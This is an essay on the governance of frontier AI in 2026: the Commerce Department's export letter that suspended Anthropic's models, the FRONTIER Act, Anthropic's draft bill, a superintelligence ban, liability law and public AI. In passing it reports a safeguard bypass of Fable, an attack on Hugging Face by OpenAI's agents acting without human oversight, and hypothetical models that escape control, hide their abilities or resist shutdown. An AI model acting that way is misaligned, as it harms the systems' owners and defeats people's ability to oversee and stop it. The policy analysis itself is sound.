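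HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the government a preview of its newest model and worked with officials to reduce the risks. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, shortly after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which draws on a copy seen by Bloomberg, reports that Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world, and threatened civil and criminal penalties.

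The export restriction covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. S&P Global (2026) explains that the company could not easily tell American users from foreign ones at that scale, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

Lutnick gave no details of the danger. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that officials seemed to have learned of a way around Fable's safeguards that amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, already known weaknesses, which it argued other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but because the letter gave no reasons, outsiders had little to check its account against.

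The legal basis was also doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. He cited a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, yet the letter's restrictions covered people from every foreign country. It is also unclear whether answering a question counts as an export, since the user receives only the answer, not the model's weights or code.

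The government's best argument is that a foreign company could acquire some of Fable's abilities through distillation, without access to its weights. In distillation, a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. But the essay draws a close parallel with ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes work out a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the rules don't treat sharing that version with a foreigner in the United States as an export. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the restriction, which ended a week later.

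On 18 June four members of Congress, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions in their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office. They asked what evidence he had, whether other models had the same ability, whether Anthropic had been able to fix the problem first, and who could end the restriction. They wanted a reply by 26 June. That day, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the department let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. It mentioned that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but did not explain what this meant. The remaining controls ended on 30 June and access returned on 1 July, as The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports. The models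 had been offline for 19 days.

Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, told Axios that the government had removed the best American models from foreign use "arbitrarily and abruptly" (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). He thought this undermined the administration's programme to sell American AI abroad. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and that the EU lost it within days. The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026) reports that some AI executives who had supported Trump because he promised to leave the industry alone now wanted formal rules.

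The episode supports Meyer and Sitaraman's criticism of presidential regulation. The letter was secret, and the policy changed within three weeks. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that no other department had needed to review the letter. S&P Global also reports that he warned that companies which ignore the voluntary review now know the department has "tools at our disposal". That threat leaves companies little choice about taking part in the review.

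Secrecy also makes it hard to rule out a bad motive. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and EFF, a digital rights group, argues that the government was punishing the company for refusing to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons and surveillance of Americans. The timing is consistent with that theory, but also with a sincere worry about a newly released model. If the government had issued a written finding, a court could have tested it.

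There is still a case for acting quickly. Lutnick's letter took effect the same evening, and a year of rule-making would have been useless if the bypass had been as serious as the one in Alder's model. Anthropic itself accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models if a statute sets out a fair process based on technical facts.

### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Two of the letter's four signatories, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, sponsored the FRONTIER Act a month later. Its section on emergency orders would settle several of their questions. It would let the Commerce Secretary restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

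In Alder's case, the Secretary would normally have to warn the company and let it fix the problem first, but could skip this step if the danger left no time. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination. It could shut down the whole model or block only certain requests, such as biology questions from anonymous users. It must describe the danger, any steps Alder could take to remove it, and when the order will end. Congress gets a copy within three days.

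Alder then has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. The Secretary must show Alder the evidence and prove that it is adequate, but may choose an official to run the hearing. The provisional order lasts at most 45 days. Before it expires, the Secretary can replace it with a final order that lasts 90 days, so Alder's model could be offline for up to 135 days before anyone had to make a fresh finding. After that, the Secretary can renew the order repeatedly, with a new finding each time. Each day of disobedience could cost Alder $10 million, and anyone who wilfully broke the order could go to prison for up to ten years.

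This is far better than a secret letter without reasons. However, Alder can go to court only after a final order, unless it claims that the law is unconstitutional. If the Secretary lets a provisional order expire, no judge considers whether the evidence justified it. A provisional order could have covered all of Anthropic's 19 days offline. A company could lose six weeks of business this way because of an election-year grudge or an official's mistake. Congress could fix this by letting a judge review provisional orders within a week or two while they remain in force.

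The U.S. House of Representatives bill also defines "imminent" strangely. An imminent catastrophic risk is a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk is a risk of mass harm, not the harm itself. On a literal reading, a risk that exists today is imminent even if the harm would probably come years later. The 1 in 50 chance from Alder's model would qualify. A model with a much smaller chance of causing a pandemic might also qualify, even if a verifier had accepted it because of its medical benefits, since the emergency power does not require the Secretary to weigh benefits.

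The Secretary need not rely on much expertise either. A final order requires a technical assessment only if the Secretary has published methods for making one, so the Secretary can avoid the requirement by publishing none. The Secretary must consult the new Under Secretary for AI Security, who can't veto the decision. The title of a post on the forum LessWrong, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, raises a related worry, because an official without a properly established office will struggle to give advice in an emergency.

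The bill is meant to replace improvised restrictions. Under it, no federal official, including the President, could use another law to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. But in June Lutnick instead cited the danger of military intelligence use. A future Secretary could do the same and argue that the new procedure doesn't apply. To prevent this, Congress would have to extend the clause to other national security grounds, which presidents of either party would probably resist.

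### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic wanted to make it harder for the government to stop a model. According to the law firm Baker Botts's summary, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the draft bill would require the Commerce Department to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model. The department would need to show a foreseeable, near-term catastrophic risk that meets the usual threshold for casualties and damage and comes from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control.

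The department would begin Alder's case with the verifier's report. Nathan Calvin, a critic quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, objects that the department would also have to explain why no lesser measure could prevent the catastrophe, and that the judge would not defer to its explanation. The judge would also have to weigh Alder's losses from a shutdown, which would be immediate and easy to count, against a 1 in 50 chance of an attack over a year. A judge might well decide that such a threat was not imminent.

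Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft by comparing it with emergency court orders for dangerous workplaces. He said the power to stop a model needed safeguards against abuse, but agreed that the bar for using it must not be so high that nobody ever does. Mowshowitz replied in thezvi that under the workplace law, a judge can issue a temporary order before the employer receives notice. He also argued that losing control of an AI system could be irreversible, unlike most workplace accidents. That seems a good reason to let a court halt a model for a few days on limited evidence and require much stronger evidence for a longer suspension.

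Anthropic's caution is understandable, since the company had just lost its newest products for 19 days, but caution was also in its commercial interest. Charlie Bullock, another commentator in thezvi, found the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act but noted that a weaker emergency power can make sense if you don't trust the executive branch with it.

The draft may not even prevent a repeat of June. Baker Botts writes that it would bar every other federal agency from suspending a model, but Cimino said it would leave export controls and other national security powers in place. If Cimino is right, a Secretary who wanted to stop Alder's model could avoid the judge by sending another letter about foreign users. The high standard of proof would then apply only to officials who chose the more careful procedure. Anthropic has since promised to rewrite parts of the draft, according to Ramzanali and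 Lenhart.

### Banning superintelligence

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, goes much further. It proposes a permanent ban on "artificial superintelligence" and a pause in advanced AI development until a new federal agency has written safety rules and set up a process for reviewing models. After the pause, that process could work much like licensing. Individuals who broke the law could spend up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". The agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that someone built.

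The summary defines a system as superintelligent if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The definition also covers a system that could plan and carry out the "disempowerment of humanity", which includes overthrowing or undermining the American government.

Whether Alder's model fits the first definition depends on which humans we compare it with. It may well match an average person at most written work, and would then be illegal even without the bypass. If we compare it with the best specialist in each field, it is probably legal, even though it helps people make a pathogen. A small model trained only for biology could be just as dangerous and fall outside the ban. The pause might have stopped Alder from training its model, depending on what counted as "advanced".

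*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from Sen. Sanders's office, makes the boundary less clear. It lists systems that can subvert a shutdown command among those to be banned. But in the summary, the agency would supervise the removal of that ability, which suggests that the rest of the system could survive. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that the sponsors had not released the full text.

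Ben Lorica, a data scientist who is generally cautious about new regulation, has a similar objection to proposals to pause AI systems that improve themselves. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) asks whether the pause would apply to a program that only helps engineers improve their training software. He is unsure what a ban would prohibit without an enforceable definition.

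Nevertheless, an emergency order only works if officials notice the danger in time and can still switch the system off. If a future system could hide its abilities and resist shutdown, a law that required proof of danger first would take effect too late. Supporters of a ban could answer Lorica by proposing to prohibit training runs above a fixed amount of computing power. This rule would be crude, because it would cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones, but developers would know in advance whether they were breaking it. Supporters would also need other countries to agree, which is why the summary makes an international prohibition part of American policy. Without one, the ban would stop American developers while their foreign competitors continued.

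### Would the incidents of 2026 have met the thresholds?

Baker Botts points out that none of the incidents leading developers had recently disclosed caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. But the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft both concern the *risk* of such harm.

The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face comes closest to meeting the FRONTIER Act's conditions. The Act lists a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight as one of its events. The Secretary would also have needed to find a foreseeable and material risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage, not counting any fall in a company's share price. The hundreds of agents that broke into Hugging Face might have broken into a hospital network or a bank next, so a preliminary determination would have been defensible. It would have come too late to stop the attack, but it could have suspended further work with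 the model.

The department would probably not have obtained a court order under Anthropic's draft. It would have had to persuade a judge that another, far more destructive attack was close, when the only attack so far had fallen well short of the threshold. Mowshowitz claims that the breach would not have triggered anything at all. He seems to be wrong at least about reporting, since Cimino says the draft requires a report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems.

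The Fable bypass would have been a much weaker case for an emergency order, if Anthropic described it accurately, because a few minor software flaws don't suggest a risk of 50 deaths. The government therefore used its strongest measure of the year against a model that might not have qualified for such an order. It had no comparable procedure ready when agents attacked a company in July.

### Would regulation protect the largest companies?

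Opponents of licensing often argue that it would end up serving the industry. Economists have known this worry as "regulatory capture" since George Stigler's work of 1971. Applied to AI, the argument runs as follows:

1. Governments need technical knowledge that the largest developers have, so those developers help to write the rules.
2. Those developers prefer rules that hurt smaller rivals more than themselves, or that barely restrict anyone.
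3. Governments usually accept much of what they propose.
4. The rules therefore protect the largest developers from competition or from real oversight.
5. The public would be better off without them.

Anthropic's draft is good evidence for the first premise and partly supports the second. It would let companies pay their own evaluators, and Bullock was surprised that it didn't require the government to license those evaluators. He expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits. But the framework behind the draft covers only companies that train very large models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. That looks more like an attempt to limit government power than a way to burden small rivals.

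The third premise is weaker. Critics attacked the draft within days, and large companies don't all want the same rules. Mowshowitz cites a report that Meta put $65 million into the 2026 campaign, which he describes as money against regulation. Meta later withdrew $25 million.

A simple calculation shows how regulation could hurt small rivals. Suppose that tests, lawyers and an outside audit cost every developer $10 million a year, whatever its size. These figures are invented for illustration:

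| Company | Annual revenue | Compliance cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | $10 billion | 0.1% |
| Birch | $200 million | 5% |
| Elm, a startup | $10 million | 100% |

Alder could easily absorb the cost, but it would force Elm to close. A compulsory wait would have a similar effect. If Elm had enough money for nine months, a 90-day licence review would use up a third of it, while Alder could keep selling its older models.

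Supporters of regulation reply that the thresholds exempt companies like Elm, and in the FRONTIER Act they mostly do. Even for a company that has just reached the large tier, with $1 billion of AI spending over three years, compliance at $10 million a year would be 3% of that spending. For the smallest company that needs a licensed verifier, it would be 0.3%. These costs are too small to explain why a new company couldn't compete with Alder, especially when computing power costs so much more.

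The exemption is only partial, though. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, notes that the basic reporting duties apply to frontier developers of any size. Elm might become a frontier developer by accident if it downloads an open model that took more than 10^26 operations to train and spends $50,000 adapting it for dentists. The bill counts the original training as well as later changes, so a regulator could decide that Elm had produced a new frontier model. The Under Secretary should make clear that minor adaptations don't create a new frontier model.

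A government without a statute still makes decisions about AI, so the fifth premise would not follow even if the first four were true. In June, Anthropic could negotiate directly with the Commerce Department, which a startup would have found much harder. At the same House hearing, Kessler would neither confirm nor deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns about the models with the White House before the letter, but insisted that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". Whatever happened, it is easier for a company to influence an official in private than a rule that competitors and critics can read in draft.

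### An industry self-regulator

Demis Hassabis's proposal would give the industry a formal role in its own regulation. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates stockbrokers. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the idea, while Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told Trump that a national AI regulator was a mistake.

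A body run by the industry could hire experts at industry salaries and change its tests faster than Congress can change a law. But FINRA, the industry body that polices US brokers, enforces federal securities law rather than relying on its members' goodwill, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves and oversees its work. Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, concludes that self-regulation can be only "a small part of a broader regulatory framework". Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, doubts that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with the commission's oversight, and expects an AI version without such an agency to be even weaker.

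Congress could answer part of this criticism by making membership compulsory and letting an agency overrule the body's decisions. But the small number of frontier developers would still be a problem. FINRA has thousands of member firms, so no single broker dominates it. An AI body might have six important members, all of which would benefit from lenient rules. If it had to decide whether to stop one member's model, the other five would be judging a direct competitor.

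## Making developers pay for harm

Licences and emergency orders work only if an official acts before the damage happens. Liability law gives a company that expects to pay for injuries its own reason to prevent them, so officials don't have to decide in advance which precautions are worthwhile. This incentive is weaker when the company expects to pay less.

### Negligence, strict liability and product liability

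Suppose Birch knows that its model for hospitals sometimes gets doses wrong. There is a 30% chance that these errors will cause $10 million in injuries. A $1 million test would cut the chance to 10%.

Under negligence, injured patients can recover money if Birch failed to take reasonable care and this caused their injuries. The test costs $1 million and prevents $2 million of expected harm, so a court would probably find it unreasonable to skip it, and Birch runs the test to avoid liability. Under strict liability, Birch pays for the injuries however careful it was. It still runs the test, because this cuts its expected payments to patients from $3 million to $1 million. Birch therefore takes the same precaution under both rules, but the remaining $1 million of expected injuries falls on the patients under negligence and on Birch under strict liability.

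American courts apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities, which means people must pay for the harm they cause even if they took reasonable precautions. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, law professor Gabriel Weil gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. He wants courts to treat frontier AI the same way.

Product liability makes a producer pay for harm from a defective product. It combines strict liability with negligence. The producer is liable for some defects no matter how careful it was, while for others the court asks whether a safer design was reasonable.

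In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan finds that only negligence clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law. Product liability may not apply, because no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service. It would also not cover cases in which the company has sold nothing, such as when a model escapes from an internal test. The July attack on Hugging Face, which came from an unreleased OpenAI model, would therefore probably fall under negligence.

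Weil objects to negligence mainly because the victim has to name a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (Weil, 2024), he argues that courts would not accept "don't build the model" as such a precaution. If nobody knows how to make a model safe, the developer may owe nothing. Ramakrishnan, who teaches at Yale, disagrees. He cites a 2014 Pennsylvania ruling that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug it should know is too harmful for anyone to use, and he expects juries to take a similar view of the reckless release of a model. The law does seem to allow such a claim, but it is easier to make about a drug that nobody should take than about a model that is useful to millions of people and dangerous in the hands of a few.

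He also has an argument against strict liability. A model that finds flaws in software might earn its developer $10 million and save other companies $100 million by letting them fix the flaws, but also help hackers do an expected $30 million in damage. If the developer must pay for all the damage, it won't release the model, even though the public would gain from the release. A court applying negligence can count the benefits to others and find the release reasonable. A government could keep strict liability and pay developers separately for such benefits, but it would have to measure them first.

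Negligence law also has gaps. It rarely covers purely financial or emotional harm, so if a developer's carelessness leads its AI sales agent to defraud a customer, the customer may have no claim against anyone. Ramakrishnan would extend the developer's duty to cover AI conduct that would be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a person did it. He would also let a jury infer carelessness from an egregious malfunction, because few victims can find or afford an independent expert on frontier models.

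### When the harm exceeds the company's assets

A company that causes harm pays at most the value of the harm or of its own assets, whichever is smaller. Suppose Birch is worth $5 billion, and its next model has a 0.1% chance of causing a $50 billion disaster. The expected harm is $50 million, but Birch would be bankrupt after paying $5 billion, so its expected payment is only $5 million. If a $20 million safeguard would remove the risk, society would gain $30 million on balance, but Birch would be spending $20 million to save $5 million.

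The incentive is even weaker for measures that make a disaster smaller. Suppose Birch could spend $1 million to help the authorities contain the damage to $10 billion instead of $50 billion. This would save society $40 million in expected harm but save Birch nothing, because $10 billion would bankrupt it too. As Weil wrote in Noema, a company in this position has no financial reason to care about further increases in the harm.

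Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better than strict liability here, because a careful company can hope to pay nothing. He imagines a developer that has $5 billion in assets, could cause a $200 billion disaster and must choose one of three safety programmes. The first three columns of the table below are his figures, and the others are calculated from them.

| Programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Cost plus expected harm to society | Cost to the company if it is always liable | Cost to the company if courts accept the programme as reasonable care |
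|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2,010 million | $60 million | $10 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1,050 million | $75 million | $50 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million | $200 million |

Under strict liability the company chooses the basic programme, which costs it $60 million. If courts treat the advanced programme as the minimum for reasonable care, the company chooses that one instead, because it costs only $50 million. Negligence therefore leads to a better choice than strict liability, but under neither rule will the company buy the comprehensive programme, which is best for society. If courts insisted on the comprehensive programme, the company would go back to the basic one, because it would rather pay $60 million and remain open to lawsuits than pay $200 million for complete protection from them.

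The largest developers have far more than $5 billion. The International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence IPOs shift the paradigm* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were each expected to be worth over $1 trillion when they first sold shares to the public. For them, the limit matters mainly for pandemics and cyberattacks that cost trillions. But a company couldn't pay out its full market value after a disaster, because its shares would collapse and victims would have to compete with its other creditors. According to an article in Common Dreams, a progressive news site, Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable.

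Liability can also make a company behave worse. After a disaster, a developer that expects to lose everything in court might rush out a risky new model in the hope of earning enough to survive. Even before a disaster, liability gives developers a reason not to look too closely for dangers, since a worrying test result can become evidence that they knew of the risk. Ramakrishnan thinks this is especially harmful in AI, where developers have most of the expertise. One of his suggestions is extra damages for developers that lose in court and had not hired independent evaluators.

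He doubts that any such change would be enough. In 2024 he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that building on liability law was the best way to regulate AI, partly because highly dangerous abilities had not yet emerged. He now writes that they are emerging and that independent experts or officials must be able to check developers' work before harm occurs.

### Insurance and compensation funds

Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability should do more than fill gaps until regulation is in place. He accepts that a company's limited assets are a problem, but thinks legislators can deal with it.

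One of his proposals is compulsory insurance, with more cover required for models with more dangerous abilities. If Birch had to insure itself for $50 billion, a fair premium would be about $50 million. Birch would then save money by buying the $20 million safeguard, because it would remove the risk the insurer was charging for. Since Birch could not train or release the model without a policy it could afford, the insurer would also be a second and probably more cautious judge of the risk.

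This depends on the insurer knowing the odds. Car insurers can learn from millions of accidents, but nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes. An insurer that guessed 1% would charge Birch ten times too much, and one that guessed 0.01% would charge it far too little. Insurers also have limited assets, and Weil concedes that no plausible policy would cover the worst cases. Strictly requiring insurance for those cases would therefore amount to a ban.

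Compensation funds and other financial backstops can provide larger sums. American nuclear law requires each reactor operator to buy private insurance and to contribute to a common pool if any operator has a serious accident. A similar pool for AI would give developers a reason to watch one another, since each would pay for the others' mistakes. But there are far fewer frontier developers than reactors to share the cost. A fund also does little to prevent accidents if a careless developer contributes no more than a careful one.

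### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil's other, more unusual proposal is to use punitive damages, which are payments on top of compensation. When a company causes a smaller harm through a weakness that could also cause a catastrophe, he would charge it for the catastrophe too, even though that has not happened.

Suppose the weakness behind Birch's possible $50 billion disaster also has a 1% chance of causing a separate $10 million incident. Birch could pay only $5 billion for the disaster, leaving $45 billion uncompensated. Because the disaster has a 0.1% chance of happening, the expected uncompensated harm is $45 million. To collect that amount on average from an incident with a 1% chance, a court would have to add $4.5 billion in punitive damages to the $10 million in compensation. Birch would then face the full expected cost of its model before any disaster.

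The proposal fails when the smaller incident is too unlikely. If it had only a 0.1% chance, the punitive damages would have to be $45 billion, which Birch couldn't pay. Replying to a reader, Weil conceded that liability is unlikely to deter disasters that rarely come with near misses. A company might also learn to prevent the small incidents without making a catastrophe any less likely, so he would give heavy weight to how closely the two risks are connected.

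The legal obstacles are serious. American courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that never occurred. He expects legislatures would have to change this, but the Constitution might prevent them. The Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards far above nine times the compensation would be constitutional, and Birch's would be 450 times. Legislators could perhaps call the payment a civil penalty and collect it for the government. Either way, someone would have to prove in court that the chance of a disaster was 0.1% and not 0.01%, an estimate that licensed verifiers would also struggle to make.

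### An economic model of liability and testing

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) uses a mathematical model to examine when liability is enough. In the model, one developer decides how novel to make an AI system. A more novel system is more useful, but its effects on other people are harder to predict.

A system has a benefit *u* and does harm *h* to each person, both measured per user when everyone has the system. The developer and *N* households each suffer *h*. An unregulated developer releases the system if *h* is no greater than *u*, but society gains only if (*N* + 1) × *h* is no greater than *u*. With 99 households and a benefit of 100, the developer would tolerate a harm of up to 100 per person, although any harm above 1 makes society worse off.

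The model has two periods. In the first, the developer either releases the system to everyone or tries it on a tiny group, and either choice reveals exactly how much harm the system causes. In the second, the developer releases the system or withdraws it.

If the developer must pay for all the harm to the households, its calculation becomes the same as society's. It chooses the right level of novelty, tests when it should and withdraws what it should, without help from a regulator.

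If a developer's liability is capped at its revenue, it still makes the right decision in the second period, because a system harmful enough to reach the cap would earn it nothing. In the first period, when nobody knows the harm yet, the cap lets the developer disregard the worst outcomes. So it builds too novel a system and releases some systems that it should have tested. Guerreiro and colleagues find that compulsory testing combined with liability corrects this, except for systems so predictable that testing them is a waste of time. Requiring a regulator to approve each release does not correct it without liability, because the developer still builds too risky a system.

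By March 2025, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) had changed their model and their advice. They assume that developers are more optimistic than the rest of society. Suppose Birch puts the chance of its $50 billion disaster at 0.01% when it is really 0.1%. Even with unlimited assets, Birch would expect to pay only $5 million, the same as when it had $5 billion and judged the odds correctly. If it had only $5 billion and also underestimated the risk, it would expect to pay $500,000.

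A tax charged in advance could make up the difference, but the right rate would depend on the developer's beliefs, and the developer could lower its tax by pretending to be more worried than it was. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore want a regulator to decide whether a system needs testing and on how many people, and then to approve or withdraw it. This works in their model even if the developer's liability is limited.

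The 2025 version does not quite overturn the earlier finding about approval, because it starts with a system the developer has already designed. It leaves out the choice of how novel a system to build, which is where approval alone failed in the 2023 version. It also treats society's estimate of the risk as correct. If the developer is the better judge, the regulator will block useful systems. In both versions, the harm from a test grows with the number of users, but the attack on Hugging Face began in a test with no customers.

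### European and American law in December 2026

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive defines software, including AI, as a product. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. A victim has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the company was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the victim's claim is likely to be true.

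Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive. They can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged private property or lost personal data. A company in Hugging Face's position would have to rely on other law. In most cases a producer also has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. An AI developer might raise this defence if someone got around its safeguards in a way that no tester had found.

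In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made negligence claims easier. It included rules on access to evidence and a presumption that a developer's or user's fault had caused the AI system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Negligence claims therefore still depend on each member state's law.

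US senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and let victims sue their developers in federal court. Ramakrishnan still lists it as a proposal, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027. California has passed narrower laws. One stops defendants from avoiding blame by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously, and another lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots.

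The best-known ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which a mother brought after her teenage son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of her claims and let her argue that the chatbot was a defective product. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's account is true, so the ruling did not establish that the company was at fault. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle the case and four related ones, so no jury decided it.

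Several families have brought similar cases against OpenAI. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, also about a teenager's suicide, the family alleges that the company shortened months of planned safety evaluation to one week to release a model before a competitor. OpenAI replied that it had tested the model thoroughly, including for risks to users' mental health.

### The call to postpone share offerings

By October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both filed confidential drafts for a first public sale of shares, the International Bar Association reported. That month, the article in Common Dreams called for a halt to such sales because a developer might cause more harm than its assets could cover. It wanted the halt to last until Congress had created a system of licensing, independent testing, liability and financial backstops.

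The article starts with limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose no more than they invested. The state grants this privilege on the assumption that insurance, regulation or a fund will deal with the harm a company does to others. No fund can compensate people for an existential catastrophe, so the article concludes that the assumption fails for frontier AI. It also warns that once pension funds own shares in AI developers, millions of households will have a financial interest in opposing any slowdown in AI development.

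The political warning is a more convincing reason to delay a public share sale than the legal argument. Shareholders in private companies also have limited liability, so Anthropic's would be just as protected without a public sale. If the company didn't spend all the proceeds on chips, a sale might even leave more money to compensate victims.

The proposed law would require a federal licence for any public offering by a frontier developer. It would also make executives and directors personally liable if they certified a model as safe without due care or overrode safety findings, and neither the company nor an insurer could pay on their behalf. The threat of losing her savings might change a director's decision, particularly if the company's bankruptcy would otherwise cost her little, even though those savings would cover almost none of a $50 billion loss.

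### Victims, workers and towns

Liability works best when an identifiable person has suffered a recognised injury. A clerk who loses her job to a model usually has no claim, because replacing workers with software is legal. People who live near a data centre can sometimes sue over noise or pollution, but a lawsuit doesn't give them a vote on whether to build it. Liability is also poorly suited to carbon emissions. Weil himself notes that victims can often trace AI harms to one system but cannot do the same for harms from greenhouse gases.

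Supporters of liability can reply that lawsuits give outsiders some influence. A plaintiff who has to prove carelessness will look for internal documents and publicise them. Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that reputational damage often deters a company more than the payment does. He also cites a study in which private lawsuits helped bring about car recalls. Still, the victims and their lawyers decide what to ask for and when to settle, so other parents had no say in the terms that ended the *Garcia* case.

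Liability may also discourage developers from releasing open weights, since they can't monitor or withdraw a model after others download it. Strict liability would make them pay for every misuse, even by strangers who had removed the safeguards. The EU directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product can be liable for its defects. Under negligence, a court could weigh the danger of open release against its benefits to researchers and defenders.

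Weil's supporters can answer that the rule is meant to discourage some releases. If a release's expected harm exceeds its benefits, the developer should hesitate. But an open model may earn its developer almost nothing, so the cost of defending a lawsuit alone could stop the release of even a harmless one.

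## Public computing power and publicly built models

Tests, licences and lawsuits restrain the companies that build powerful models, but they don't give anyone else a model to use. Some people therefore want governments to provide "public AI", meaning computing power, data or models that public bodies supply or govern for public purposes. One form is a "public option", a government-backed AI service that people can choose instead of a private one.

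### Why the public might need its own AI

The case for universal access begins with need. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025) quotes the Public AI Network, an advocacy group, which holds that some capabilities matter so much for taking part in public life that everyone should have them. A clerk looking for a new job is at a disadvantage without AI if the other applicants use it to prepare. But she can still write her own application letter, so her need is a matter of degree. The claim is more convincing for a school or city that has rebuilt its work around a model and can't easily go back.

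The case also depends on who controls the technology. In *Policy 101*, Schneier, Hubbard and Nazir object that a handful of companies develop the frontier models, although these rest on decades of publicly funded research. But the clerk can already use several chatbots for free, and developers can download many models. In *Public AI*, a white paper for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues (2025) cite a count in which 66% of the large general models released in 2023 were open. For most people, dependence on companies that can change the price, the rules or the product at any time is a bigger problem than the current price.

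Anthropic's customers experienced this during the shutdown of June 2026. But the government caused that shutdown, and officials could have switched off a public service even more easily. The shutdown is a good reason to have several providers, but a weak reason to trust the state more than a company.

Finally, supporters argue that regulation can't replace a public alternative, which is only partly true. American regulators widened access to the telephone by making private companies serve remote farms, but it is harder to make a company build something it doesn't want to. AI Singapore, a national programme, made its SEA-LION models for languages such as Khmer, Lao and Burmese because the big developers had neglected them. A government could also pay a private company to do this work, so the argument mostly supports spending public money on neglected uses and keeping some expertise outside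 the largest companies. It doesn't yet show that the state should run a chatbot for everyone.

### Utility rules for private companies

Ganesh Sitaraman, a critic of "presidential regulation", and Alex Pascal want both public provision and stricter rules for private companies. According to Sieker and colleagues, Sitaraman and Pascal's proposal would treat AI companies with great market power somewhat like electricity or railway companies.

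Suppose Alder, the very large developer, also rents out computing power, and Birch trains its hospital model on Alder's machines. Alder also sells a hospital product, so it has a reason to charge Birch more or keep the newest chips for itself. A non-discrimination rule would make Alder offer Birch the same terms as its own product team. Structural separation would bar Alder from owning both businesses. Separation is easier to police, because nobody has to prove subtle favouritism, but it gives up whatever Alder saves by designing its data centres and models together. The proposal also limits foreign ownership, which may help national security but does little for access.

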